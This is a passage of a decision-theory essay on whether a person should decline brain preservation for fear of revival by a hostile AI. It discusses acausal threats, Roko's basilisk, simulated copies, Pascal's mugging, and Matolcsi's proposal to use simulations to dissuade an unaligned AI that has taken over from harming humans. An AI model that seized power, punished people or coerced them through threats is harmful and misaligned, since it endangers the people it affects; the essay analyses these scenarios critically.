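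In the game of chicken above, A would settle just under 55/59 of the time, or about 93%, when B stands firm. B then expects slightly less than the 5 it would have got if both had settled. A expects about −2.5, compared with 1 if it always settled. A gives up this difference of about 3.5 to avoid rewarding B's firmness, which achieves nothing if B committed without considering how anyone would respond.

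Commenters on Samin's post found other weaknesses. The strategy assumes you know what the other side stands to gain and lose, and Samin recommends refusing when you don't. It also works less well when people can make a second offer. A proposer could ask for $9 and, if you refuse, fall back on an even split, for an average of 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 ≈ $7.20. Samin would refuse every early offer from such a person and randomise only on the last one. But sometimes a partner makes a better offer because they have learned something new, and you may not be able to tell them from someone exploiting your strategy.

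Another commenter raised the case of a boulder rolling towards your car. You swerve, because refusing to swerve wouldn't make boulders less likely to roll. A threatener therefore gains by seeming unable to change course, like a boulder, or by sending something that really can't. Companies do something similar when they make customers deal with staff who have no authority to make concessions. Samin would swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody set rolling to make you swerve. That is the right distinction, but it only helps people who can tell which kind of boulder is coming.

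A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made the most serious objection, that the victim and the threatener face the same problem. Each wants a policy that ignores the other's commitments, the victim so that threatening brings no benefit and the threatener so that refusing brings none. Victims might have some advantage, such as cooperation among themselves, but the mixed strategy doesn't provide one. Nobody in the discussion could derive the strategy from a formal version of logical decision theory.

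### What could reach Anna

Most of these results depend on abilities that Anna lacks. An AI would have to read her very precisely to tell whether she would give in 0.1% of the time or never. If it set one policy for everybody, the relevant q would be the share of people whom the threat persuades. Anna can't choose that share, so tossing a heavily weighted coin over her own decision would achieve nothing. In the earlier example of an AI that wanted brains, punishing someone used resources worth a thousandth of a brain to the AI, so that policy would be unprofitable only if the threat persuaded fewer than about one person in a thousand.

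Anna also can't bind herself absolutely. According to *Precommitments*, a forum post from April 2026, no human can, because people can always change their minds. The post borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" to describe people, meaning that others can judge their intentions with more than guesswork but less than certainty. Being able to change her mind makes Anna's resolution never to give in less convincing, but it also lets her correct a mistake. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't be binding.

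Declining preservation is an exception. Anna can change her mind while she is alive, but nobody can undo her choice after her cremation. A commitment can pressure someone to yield only if they know about it, as when a driver in a game of chicken sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. Anna will have chosen before the AI exists, without seeing its commitments, so they can't pressure her.

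The results about fair splits and fallback deals don't apply to Anna. They concern agents who each have something the other can't simply take, and if a hostile AI has Anna's brain, it doesn't need her agreement. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* says that a superintelligence facing humanity would take what it wanted and give people no more attention than it would give ants.

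One failure could still affect her. A young AI might expect many people to give in, lock itself into punishing refusers, and then have to punish them even after finding that almost nobody had given in. In the last section's example, refusing was better only if AIs that would punish her even when they expected her to refuse added fewer than about 3.6 hostile futures in 1,000. Rash commitments would add to those futures. I doubt they would add many, because an AI trained on human writing would probably know how few people have given in to such threats before it was able to commit to anything.

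Anna could also be caught in a race between two AIs. A hostile AI might threaten to torment revived people unless a benevolent one made concessions. Her policy towards threats would not matter then, because the benevolent AI would decide whether to give in. If it refused, or used the mixed strategy and the coin came up wrong, she could be tormented.

Suppose the possibility of being taken hostage adds 2 hostile futures in 1,000 if Anna's brain is in storage and 0.5 if it isn't. With L at 20G, the value of staying revivable falls from −110G to −150G. The value of refusing, when the punishing AIs expect her to refuse, falls from −59G to −69G. This possibility therefore strengthens the case for declining preservation. But if the benevolent AI cared about strangers as much as about people who had once lived, the hostile AI could create new minds and threaten them instead, so storing Anna's brain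 would add very little to her risk.

A benevolent AI could protect hostages with what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a surrogate goal. It would build a successor that cared slightly more about something harmless, such as keeping a certain pattern of lights switched on, than about the people the AI wanted to protect. The successor would concede no more than the original AI, but a threatener would do better to threaten the lights, and nobody would suffer if the threatener carried out the threat. This arguably works only if the AI adopts the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so Anna would be relying on its developers not to have prevented it from doing so.

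## What changes if you might be the simulated copy?

Until now, Anna has known that she is the living original and that an AI would punish her only later, by punishing a revived version of her. A threatener that can run simulated copies could make her doubt that she is the original, even if it has no way of reaching the original. It would tell her that it is running N copies of her, that each copy has her memories and faces the same choice, and that it will torment every copy that refuses.

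The best-known example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to say that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender anyway, because he can no longer be sure that he isn't the duplicate.

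### Not knowing which one you are

Dr. Evil's doubt is an example of self-locating uncertainty. He knows what the world contains, but not which of two people in it he is. Self-locating uncertainty can also be about time. Elga describes a man locked in the boot of his car who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by the second waking he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he knows everything about the night except what time it is.

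Elga's rule is that if several people in your world are in states that feel exactly like yours, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of them. With N = 9 there are nine copies and one original, so the chance of being a copy is 9 in 10. The rule applies only to copies you believe exist, so it doesn't require you to take seriously every story in which you are a brain in a vat.

The argument for the rule uses a biased coin. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and then duplicate him whatever the result. Elga claims that when Al wakes up:

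1. He should think heads is 10% likely, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, heads should still be 10% likely, because the duplication didn't depend on the coin.
3. If he instead learned "either it was heads and I'm Al, or it was tails and I'm the duplicate", heads should again be 10% likely.

By step 2, "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and by step 3, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate", so Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

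Step 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version of the case where only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. If Al trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate has the same memories, so whoever woke up would be sure the coin had landed heads, although it lands tails nine times in ten. An opponent can reply that if the memories are evidence of being Al, they are also evidence about the coin, and that Elga has assumed they aren't.

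Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that having no idea which person you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. The rule also has a problem if there are infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers, because each number gets a probability of zero even though you are certain to have one of them. On some theories of evidence, a person who really sees her hands has evidence that a deceived copy lacks, even if the two can't feel any difference.

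### Why a causal decision theorist may give in

Suppose giving in would cost Anna 10 and torment would cost her 1,000. With nine copies, she can expect to lose:

- Give in: 10
- Refuse: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

A causal decision theorist gives in to the threat. Her choice can't change whether she is a copy, so she keeps the probability that she is one at 90% whatever she decides. But if she is a copy, refusing will cause her own future torment, so the threat is no longer acausal. Neal used similar reasoning to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates your thoughts.

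With these numbers, Anna should give in if she thinks her chance of being a copy is above 1%, so doubts about the exact figure of 9 in 10 matter little. The objection about evidence could matter more if it let her be almost certain that she was the original. But if all ten Annas reasoned that way, nine would be wrong and would be tormented.

Anna can't protect herself here by denying that a copy would be her, although that would remove most of her worries about resurrection. Dr. Evil doesn't think of the duplicate as himself either. A copy who holds this view will still feel the pain. Anna would be safe only if she were confident that computed minds feel nothing, because then her own feelings would show that she was the original.

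She might also doubt that the copies exist. Elga's rule doesn't cover this, and the two main ways of extending it disagree. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) explains both. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours possibilities with more observers.

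The standard test is Sleeping Beauty, the puzzle behind the word "thirder". Researchers wake her once if a fair coin lands heads, and twice, with amnesia in between, if it lands tails. When she wakes, self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2 and self-indication gives it 1/3. For Anna the gap can be much larger:

| Chance that the message is true | Copies claimed | Chance of being a copy, self-sampling | Chance of being a copy, self-indication |
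|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

Under self-sampling, her chance of being a copy cannot exceed the chance that the message is true. Under self-indication, a threatener can overcome almost any doubt by claiming more copies, unless she finds larger claims correspondingly harder to believe.

Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with advising surrender, because Dr. Evil could have defended himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own, and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this kind of "brain race". Suppose that, besides the threatener's nine copies of Anna, a protector runs 90 and will torment any that give in.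 Anna would then expect to lose 10 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 910 by giving in and 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 by refusing, so she should refuse.

### Refusing before the copies exist

Anna has a reason to give in only once the message has arrived. If she chooses a policy beforehand, the usual case for refusing threats applies, because a threatener that knows she would refuse has no reason to run the copies. On the figures above, refusing is the better policy if people who would refuse are threatened less than about 1.1% (10/900) as often as people who would give in.

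Dr. Evil has an even simpler reason to adopt this policy. Before the letter arrives, he knows that he is the original, and he doesn't care about duplicates, so a policy of refusing has no downside for him, however many the Force makes. After reading the letter, he has a strong reason to abandon the policy. Under causal decision theory (CDT), what he should do changes over time, as it does for a program that is about to be copied.

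However, the most reliable way to find out whether Anna would refuse is to run a copy of her and watch, which already gives the threatener a copy to torment. Her policy prevents this only if the threatener can predict her refusal without simulating her, for example from what she has written about threats.

### If nobody has made a threat

A future AI can't send a message to the Anna who is alive today. It could only simulate her as she was on the evening of her decision. She would then have to wonder, without being prompted, whether she was already in such a simulation.

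The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* presents a general version of this worry. You ask yourself whether to devote your life to creating observers who face the same question and will suffer horribly if they answer no. Nobody is blackmailing you, but you might be one of these observers, created by someone who answered yes, in which case you will suffer if you answer no.

The post also argues that you are likely to be a simulated copy. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question in an ordinary world, but nearly everybody does in a world full of simulated people created to consider it. So the fact that you are considering it favours the second kind of world by 10,000 to 1.

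That ratio alone doesn't make the second world likely, because the result also depends on how likely that world was to begin with. A starting probability of one in a million rises to about 1%, but one in a trillion rises only to one in 100 million. The hypothesis also has this advantage because it was designed to fit the thought. A world full of simulated people thinking about herons would get a similar boost whenever you thought about a heron.

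We can imagine a world full of simulated people who face the same question as you and will suffer if they answer yes. The fact that you're considering the question is as much evidence for that world as for one where they suffer if they answer no. So even if it showed that you were probably simulated, you still wouldn't know which answer was safe. A commenter made a similar point about the many goals that somebody might punish you for not pursuing.

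The post's author later also suggested that the number of others thinking the same thought might be irrelevant, because exactly one observer is you on either hypothesis. Unlike the objection from opposite punishments, this reply depends on the unsettled question of how to reason about your own existence.

The simulations also exist only if somebody was persuaded to build them. If everyone who reasons as you do answers no, none of you will build any. Answering yes would mean giving up your own goals and becoming the torturer you feared.

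The argument would work if Anna had independent evidence that most people in her position were simulated and that the simulators punished refusal. A causal decision theorist should then give in, as she would after receiving the message. Without such evidence, Anna has no reason to change her decision. If she lives in one of Turchin's simulations of history, somebody has already revived her, but her note might still persuade a considerate simulator not to move her to the afterlife.

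### Simulating the AI instead

People could also use this kind of uncertainty to influence an AI. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007 and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls it "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's version is a promise about what people will do if they succeed in building an AI that shares their values:

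1. They will run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations will be good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over its world.
2. If the simulated AI spares its humans, and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, they will give it 10 planets in the real universe.
3. It must make the change before it becomes clever enough to check whether it is in a simulation.
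4. If it harms the humans or starts checking, it will get at most a server to run on.

An AI that had taken over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and assigns probability p to being simulated. Sparing the humans gains it 10 planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so it should spare them when 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%).

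An AI with modest goals should be easier to influence. Casper explains that an AI that always wants more resources may ignore the possibility of being simulated, because it has so much more to gain if its universe is real. An AI that can nearly achieve its goal with few resources has less reason to ignore that possibility. Matolcsi would therefore ask more of an AI that only wants to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. If the AI thinks it is 50% likely to be simulated and would certainly survive if it isn't, its overall chances of survival are 100%, 75% and at most 62.5%.

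Matolcsi insists that this isn't a threat, because the AI should be glad that the simulators created it even if it refuses their offer. That seems right for the AI that wants planets. If the simulators knew it would never accept, they would have no reason to run the simulations, and the AI would be no better off. Matolcsi's claim is less clear for an AI that cares what happens to each of its copies. Soares argued in the comments that such an AI would see many badly treated copies as a threat and ignore it.

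Soares also thought that the number of simulations didn't matter to an AI that cares about the world outside them. Matolcsi accepted that such an AI might not care whether people ran a million simulations for 10 planets each or one simulation for 10 million. But the first AI to take over might reason causally, in which case its chance of being a simulated copy would matter.

### Who would pay, and for whom?

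The planets have to come from worlds where humanity succeeded. Soares's main objection was that such worlds may be too rare to supply enough for all the others. He thinks of the worlds as branches of a quantum multiverse. If our success required 75 fair coin tosses to all go our way, there is about one successful branch for every 4 × 10^22 failures. Even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they couldn't get one star for each doomed world.

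Matolcsi and another commenter replied that small accidents make more difference than this. Quantum chance helped determine whether Soares was born. If Soares's work on AI safety reduces the risk of disaster by even one in 10 billion, the successful branches can't be as rare as one in 4 × 10^22. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, but guessed that they wouldn't be if they began today. The survivors of an earlier split would also be less like us and would have many more doomed civilisations to save.

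Soares then argued that the survivors wouldn't know whom to save. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas molecules in a room, but much harder to pick out the arrangements that could have come from gas squeezed into one corner long ago. Similarly, the survivors could easily imagine plausible civilisations that an AI had destroyed, but most of these would never have existed.

Each bit of information they lacked would halve the resources they could give any one civilisation. It takes 75 halvings to reduce a universe to a star, and if only one branch in a billion survives, that accounts for about 30 of them. Soares guessed that at least 50 bits would be missing even after an enormous effort, which brings the total to 80 halvings and leaves us a thirty-second of a star. He thought 1,000 missing bits quite possible, which would leave practically nothing.

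The simulated civilisation doesn't have to be ours, as long as the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed, and each successful one simulates two failures. Then for every real AI that takes over, there are two simulated ones. An AI that knows only this should think it is two-thirds likely to be simulated, even if no simulation matches its world exactly.

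Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question, with judges to settle it. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the argument about missing information was wrong. The successful civilisation wouldn't need to guess which civilisations had existed, because it could wait until real aliens in its territory were about to launch a dangerous AI and use that AI for its test.

Soares still thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. Friendly aliens could tell the AI openly that they would trade a star for a stored copy of the people it had destroyed. Soares called this "sale to local aliens" and expected the results to be strange rather than pleasant, since other aliens might buy us for reasons of their own. But Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would buy us because of an agreement like Matolcsi's wasn't vanishingly small. Matolcsi still wanted some simulations,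 to influence AIs that could see there were no friendly aliens nearby.

One commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could run counter-simulations too, rewarding simulated younger AIs for ignoring humanity. This is Elga's brain race again, but Matolcsi thinks humans could win it by offering more. Many people would give up 10 planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up 10 to gain one.

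That assumes people will keep the promise once they are safe. One commenter compared it to a child's resolution to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well spend one part in a hundred million of his money that way. Sparing the Earth might delay the AI's expansion into space by a year, which Matolcsi estimates would lose it at most that fraction of the resources it could reach. The commenter replied that people who always had a good use for more resources might resent giving up even a tiny fraction.

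The missing information seems to be a smaller problem than getting anybody to pay. Even if people do pay, Matolcsi admits that the AI might kill billions while taking over, because winning quickly could be worth more to it than the planets it would forfeit.

The same reasoning suggests we are probably simulated too. Matolcsi accepts this but sees no clear reason to act differently, because the simulators would be testing the AI, not us.

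A similar promise might protect Anna. People could simulate AIs that find a store of preserved brains, and reward the AIs that leave unwilling people's brains alone. An AI that wanted her for research might accept, because it would lose so little. An AI that wanted her to suffer would be harder to satisfy. For AIs with objectionable goals, Matolcsi suggests a harmless substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might get 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones.

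### Can benevolent copies rescue someone?

If a hostile AI had already revived Anna in another universe, nobody could reach it to stop it. Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, proposes that benevolent AIs could still rescue her:

1. The hostile AI is simulating Anna in unbearable pain.
2. A benevolent AI elsewhere creates 1,000 copies of her next moment. They remember the pain, but it has stopped or greatly eased.
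3. Anna now has 1,001 next moments, and the torture continues in only one. If she is equally likely to find herself in any of them, her chance of relief is about 99.9%.
4. The benevolent AI gives the relieved copies good lives.
5. The hostile AI computes another moment of torture, and the benevolent AI repeats the procedure for that moment.

If hostile AIs run H copies of a tortured person's next moment and benevolent AIs run B, the chance that the torture continues into that moment is H / (H + B). If H = 10 and B = 90 at every moment, the chance that it is still continuing is 10% after one moment and 0.1% after three. Even if H and B are equal, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten moments.

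This method depends on a very permissive theory of identity, in which any moment that remembers Anna's present one counts as her next moment, even if nothing she experienced caused it. The chances must also depend only on the number of copies. Turchin admits that a simulation using more energy might count for more, in which case the hostile AI could respond by running Anna on a larger machine. If hostile AIs weren't heavily outnumbered, they could also use the method in reverse, to pull people out of happy lives.

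The benevolent AI also wouldn't know who was suffering, so it would have to create moments of relief for every possible person, sharing the work with AIs in other universes. Turchin suggests that a person in agony could give the scheme a 10% to 50% chance of working, which seems very high given how many assumptions it depends on.

In an earlier forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, Turchin had the benevolent AI copy the moment of agony itself and then relieve the copies. Turchin admitted this would multiply the total suffering by 1,000. A commenter said something had gone terribly wrong if preventing suffering meant simulating huge numbers of people in agony. Turchin then changed the plan so that the AI would copy only the relieved moment.

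The change doesn't answer the more basic objection that the hostile computation still runs. Suppose it tortures Anna for 100 moments. The rescue adds 100,000 new lives that begin with relief, but all 100 moments of agony still happen. By Turchin's reckoning, Anna has about one chance in 10^300 of still being in the hostile simulation after those 100 moments, yet an Anna is certain to be there, and she remembers all of them.

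Turchin concedes that the number of suffering moments doesn't fall, but argues that each one now has an immediate way out. One commenter called this an "algorithmic trick without ethical value", because creating any other happy people would do as much good. Another said they would take no comfort during intense suffering from knowing that people who had once been just like them were now happy.

The critics are right that the rescue doesn't remove any bad outcomes. It only adds good ones, so the bad ones make up a smaller share of the total. A selfish person who fully accepted Turchin's theory of identity would still have a reason to want the rescue. Turchin notes that updateless theories may give a different answer. Someone who compared the overall consequences of each policy would value the new lives for their own sake, but wouldn't count the torture as prevented.

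The scheme might prevent some torture indirectly. If Anna believed in it, a threat to torment her copies would frighten her less, so a hostile AI would have less reason to make the threat. The scheme wouldn't deter an AI that wanted the torture for its own sake, because that AI would still have its victim. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin calls the whole idea controversial.

Anna's note could also prevent a rescue. A benevolent AI that took it literally wouldn't create any copies of her, even ones it meant to relieve. If she thinks the scheme might work, she could add "unless a hostile AI has already revived me". But the benevolent AI could rarely find out whether that had happened, so she would be giving it permission to create thousands of copies of her just in case.

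## How much weight do such remote possibilities deserve?

The earlier examples gave Anna a 1% chance of a hostile revival because round numbers make the sums easy. If the real chance is a hundred million times smaller, her options still rank in the same order, because every term shrinks by the same factor. But how to respond to a 1% risk would be one of the major decisions of her life, while a risk of one in ten billion might not be worth the time it takes to sign a form.

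### A chain of conditions

In a forum thread about Roko's argument, a worried user guessed that responding to the threat changed the odds of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 100. Another user put the chance of such a punishment at about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100, because five things would all have to be true:

1. Enough of the person's brain state survives to recreate her.
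2. A future AI finds it worthwhile to simulate her.
3. It objects to what she did so strongly that it would rather torment her than use the simulation for anything else.
4. It acts from anger or something similar, since tormenting her can no longer achieve anything.
5. No other powerful AI stops it.

The forum user didn't give a figure for each step, so the chances below are illustrative. They multiply to the same total, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10 billion. The last column shows how much that total changes when one chance varies and the others are held fixed.

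| Condition, given the ones above it | Illustrative chance | Range someone might defend | Total across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough of Anna survives | 10% | 1% to 50% | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 2 billion |
| An AI bothers to recreate her | 1% | 0.1% to 50% | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 200 million |
| It would rather torment her for refusing than use her for something else | 0.1% | 0.001% to 10% | 1 in 1 trillion to 1 in 100 million |
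| It follows through although her choice is past | 0.1% | 0.001% to 10% | 1 in 1 trillion to 1 in 100 million |
| Nobody stops it | 10% | 1% to 100% | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1 billion |

The total is 1 in 100 quadrillion if every chance is at the bottom of its range, and 1 in 400 if every chance is at the top. Nobody has measured any of the five. The surveys of neuroscientists and physicians are relevant to the first, but they cover only opinions about well-preserved brains. A factor-of-100 margin therefore looks much too narrow.

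Multiplying like this can also understate a danger if the conditions tend to come true together. An AI with a policy of punishing refusers would recreate Anna to punish her, so the second, third and fourth conditions would all follow from that one fact. If 1 in 1,000 of the AIs that might come to power had such a policy, the combined probability would be 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. The forum user's fourth condition also leaves out updateless AIs, which might carry out the punishment without any anger. But an AI would rarely gain anything by punishing people for refusing revival, so 1 in 1,000 is probably far too high.

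The forum user added that an AI tormenting random simulated people to punish you would still be very unlikely. The worried user objected that the AI wouldn't need an exact copy, only one that couldn't tell it was simulated. The other user didn't understand how controlling such a copy would influence someone in the distant past, and gave the idea no weight.

Anna's decision depends on how much her choice changes the risk, and that change is smaller than any of these totals. If her chance of torment is 1.1 in 10 billion when she refuses and 1 in 10 billion when she accepts, refusing adds only 1 in 100 billion.

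### Pascal's mugging

A tiny probability is enough reason to ignore a threat only if the stakes are limited, and endless torment has no obvious limit. Yudkowsky described the general problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused, using magic powers from outside our simulated world. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

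The stranger is almost certainly lying. But formal versions of Occam's razor lower a claim's probability according to the length of its shortest description, and this enormous number takes only a few symbols to describe. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so someone who simply multiplies the two should hand over the money. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he worried that an AI built to decide this way would.

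In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver the larger sum. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

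Anna's fear can grow in the same way. At a probability of 1 in 10 billion, a trillion years of torment comes to 100 years in expectation. If she imagines a quadrillion years at the same probability, it comes to 100,000 years, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

*Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, a forum post from April 2026, rejects the comparison because the mugger's magic powers are absurd, whereas many people expect a superintelligent AI to appear on this planet within decades. That is a fair point about whether such an AI will exist, but it isn't evidence that the AI would recreate people or punish them. The post also concludes that a worried person should comply even if the chance is small, because nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture. The mugging works through the same reasoning, and anyone could control a person who followed it by describing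 a worse torture.

An AI could have the same weakness. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to have more paperclips. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to rid it of paperclips unless the AI pays. The AI would pay even if it gave the claim only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, so it might change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

### Ways out and their costs

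One solution is to use a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Suppose giving in would lower Anna's utility by 1, and no outcome can lower it by more than 1,000,000. A 1 in 10 billion chance of the worst outcome then reduces her expected utility by at most 0.0001, however long the torment lasts, so she shouldn't give in.

This has strange results near the limit. If 1,000 years of torment already counts as −999,000, a trillion years can count as only slightly worse. Suppose Anna must choose between 1,000 years for certain and a gamble with a 99.8% chance of a trillion years and a 0.2% chance of escaping. The gamble is worth −998,000, so on this view she should take it, which most people would find appalling.

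Another solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* explores this approach but concedes that the cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on how people divide up their risks. If Anna ignores every risk below one in a million, she will ignore a habit that has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing her each day, even though her risk over 50 years is about 0.9%. She could add up the daily risks first, but then she would need a rule for which risks to combine.

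Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any solution of this kind has some drawback. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses a series of trades to explain one of these drawbacks. Suppose you are certain to get one more happy year. Someone offers to make the reward ten times as long if you accept a 0.1% reduction in your chance of getting it. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After about 23,000 trades, you have a 1 in 10 billion chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing.

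Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it tells you to keep trading, and "timid" if it lets you turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one must also beat anything the second one beats. You could then say that every trade is an improvement but the last prospect is worse than the first.

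Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities are both timid approaches. For Anna, a high limit on utility seems the least bad choice. It gives strange results only when she compares outcomes that are already extreme, whereas a reckless approach would let anyone manipulate her with a frightening enough story.

A different approach is to treat larger claims as less likely, as Bostrom's Pascal did at first. If a threat ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, exaggerating it doesn't increase the expected harm. Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* describes a problem with this approach. Someone who starts with a low enough probability that a stranger can save a googolplex of lives should apparently go on thinking he is a fraud whatever she sees, even if he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

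The usual justification for such a penalty also barely applies to Anna's case. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position is probably mistaken. But the torment Anna fears has only one victim, so the penalty would have to depend on how long the torment lasts. That makes some sense, because a longer simulation uses more resources and gives others more time to intervene. But nobody knows whether a torment ten times as long is ten times less likely.

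In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) defends a less demanding rule than maximising expected value. The rule requires you to choose one option over another only if that option gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. By itself, this would leave many ordinary gambles undecided. But we are very uncertain how good the world is apart from our own choices, and Tarsney shows that, with enough of this uncertainty, the rule requires many of the gambles that expected value recommends. It doesn't require those that depend on sufficiently small chances of extreme outcomes. Anna could therefore ignore a remote enough threat without being irrational, although the rule wouldn't necessarily forbid giving in.

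The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues more bluntly in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it gives bad results. This doesn't tell us how to recognise when the theory has failed, but if Anna's answer changes whenever she imagines a longer torment, that is a good sign that it has.

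### Opposite demands

In his original wager, Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A familiar reply is that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who rewards only atheists. Similarly, if one AI might punish Anna for refusing revival, another might punish her for accepting, perhaps because it doesn't want a rival to have her brain.

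Let s be the chance that an AI punishes Anna for refusing, t the chance that one punishes her for accepting, and L the harm of the punishment. Refusing then carries (s − t) × L more expected harm than accepting. The two possibilities cancel only if s and t are exactly equal. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that when the stakes are finite but astronomical, even a tiny difference would dominate an AI's decision. Opposite demands therefore don't help someone who puts no limit on L. But if L can't exceed 1,000,000 and s and t differ by less than one in a million, the threats matter less to Anna than a harm of 1.

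The worried user denied that the chances nearly cancel. Not knowing what a superintelligence will want is different from knowing that opposite demands are equally likely. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can tell that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen. Similarly, an AI that wants to exist will presumably want people to help create it. That is also the demand most people have heard of, so they are most likely to respond to it.

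Another user replied that we have a good theory of chess but nothing comparable for how superintelligences deal with each other. How well known a demand is among humans also has very little effect on which AI comes to exist. If several AIs are possible, making one more likely makes the others less likely, so they don't all want the same help.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* answers that AIs able to compete for influence over the past should also be able to cooperate, and would gain more by doing so. They might then agree on a single demand, but they could also agree to make no threats, which would spare them all from having to carry any out.

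The worried user is right that not knowing which chance is larger doesn't make them equal, but Anna still needs some evidence about which is larger before she has a reason to act. Even if an AI would naturally want people to help create it, it would have no equally natural reason to demand that they agree or refuse to be revived. Suppose she is 51% confident that s is larger than t by some amount d, and 49% confident that t is larger by the same amount. Her best estimate of the difference is then 0.02 × d, and even that depends on favoring s slightly, which she couldn't justify.

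### Ordinary norms

The researcher Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that people worry too much about a single distant agent making demands. In the usual story, two civilisations that can't communicate simulate each other, each simulation contains further simulations, and they eventually reach a deal. Critch thinks that agents like this would do something else:

1. Simulating each other is expensive. They can reach agreement more cheaply by writing arguments or proofs about how the other reasons, and some kinds of proof do this without an infinite regress.
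2. Once they rely on arguments, they have no need to deal with one partner at a time. They do better by working out what a great many agents would value, since all of those agents might reward them.
3. They can also influence which rules the whole group accepts, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.
4. The rules they agree on will probably be simple ones that many kinds of beings have reason to want. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent.

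Critch compares this process to moral philosophy and expects the resulting norms to resemble ordinary human decency. He doesn't discuss resurrection, but reviving someone who refused seems clearly to cross a boundary without consent. If he is right, these norms would protect Anna's refusal rather than punish it.

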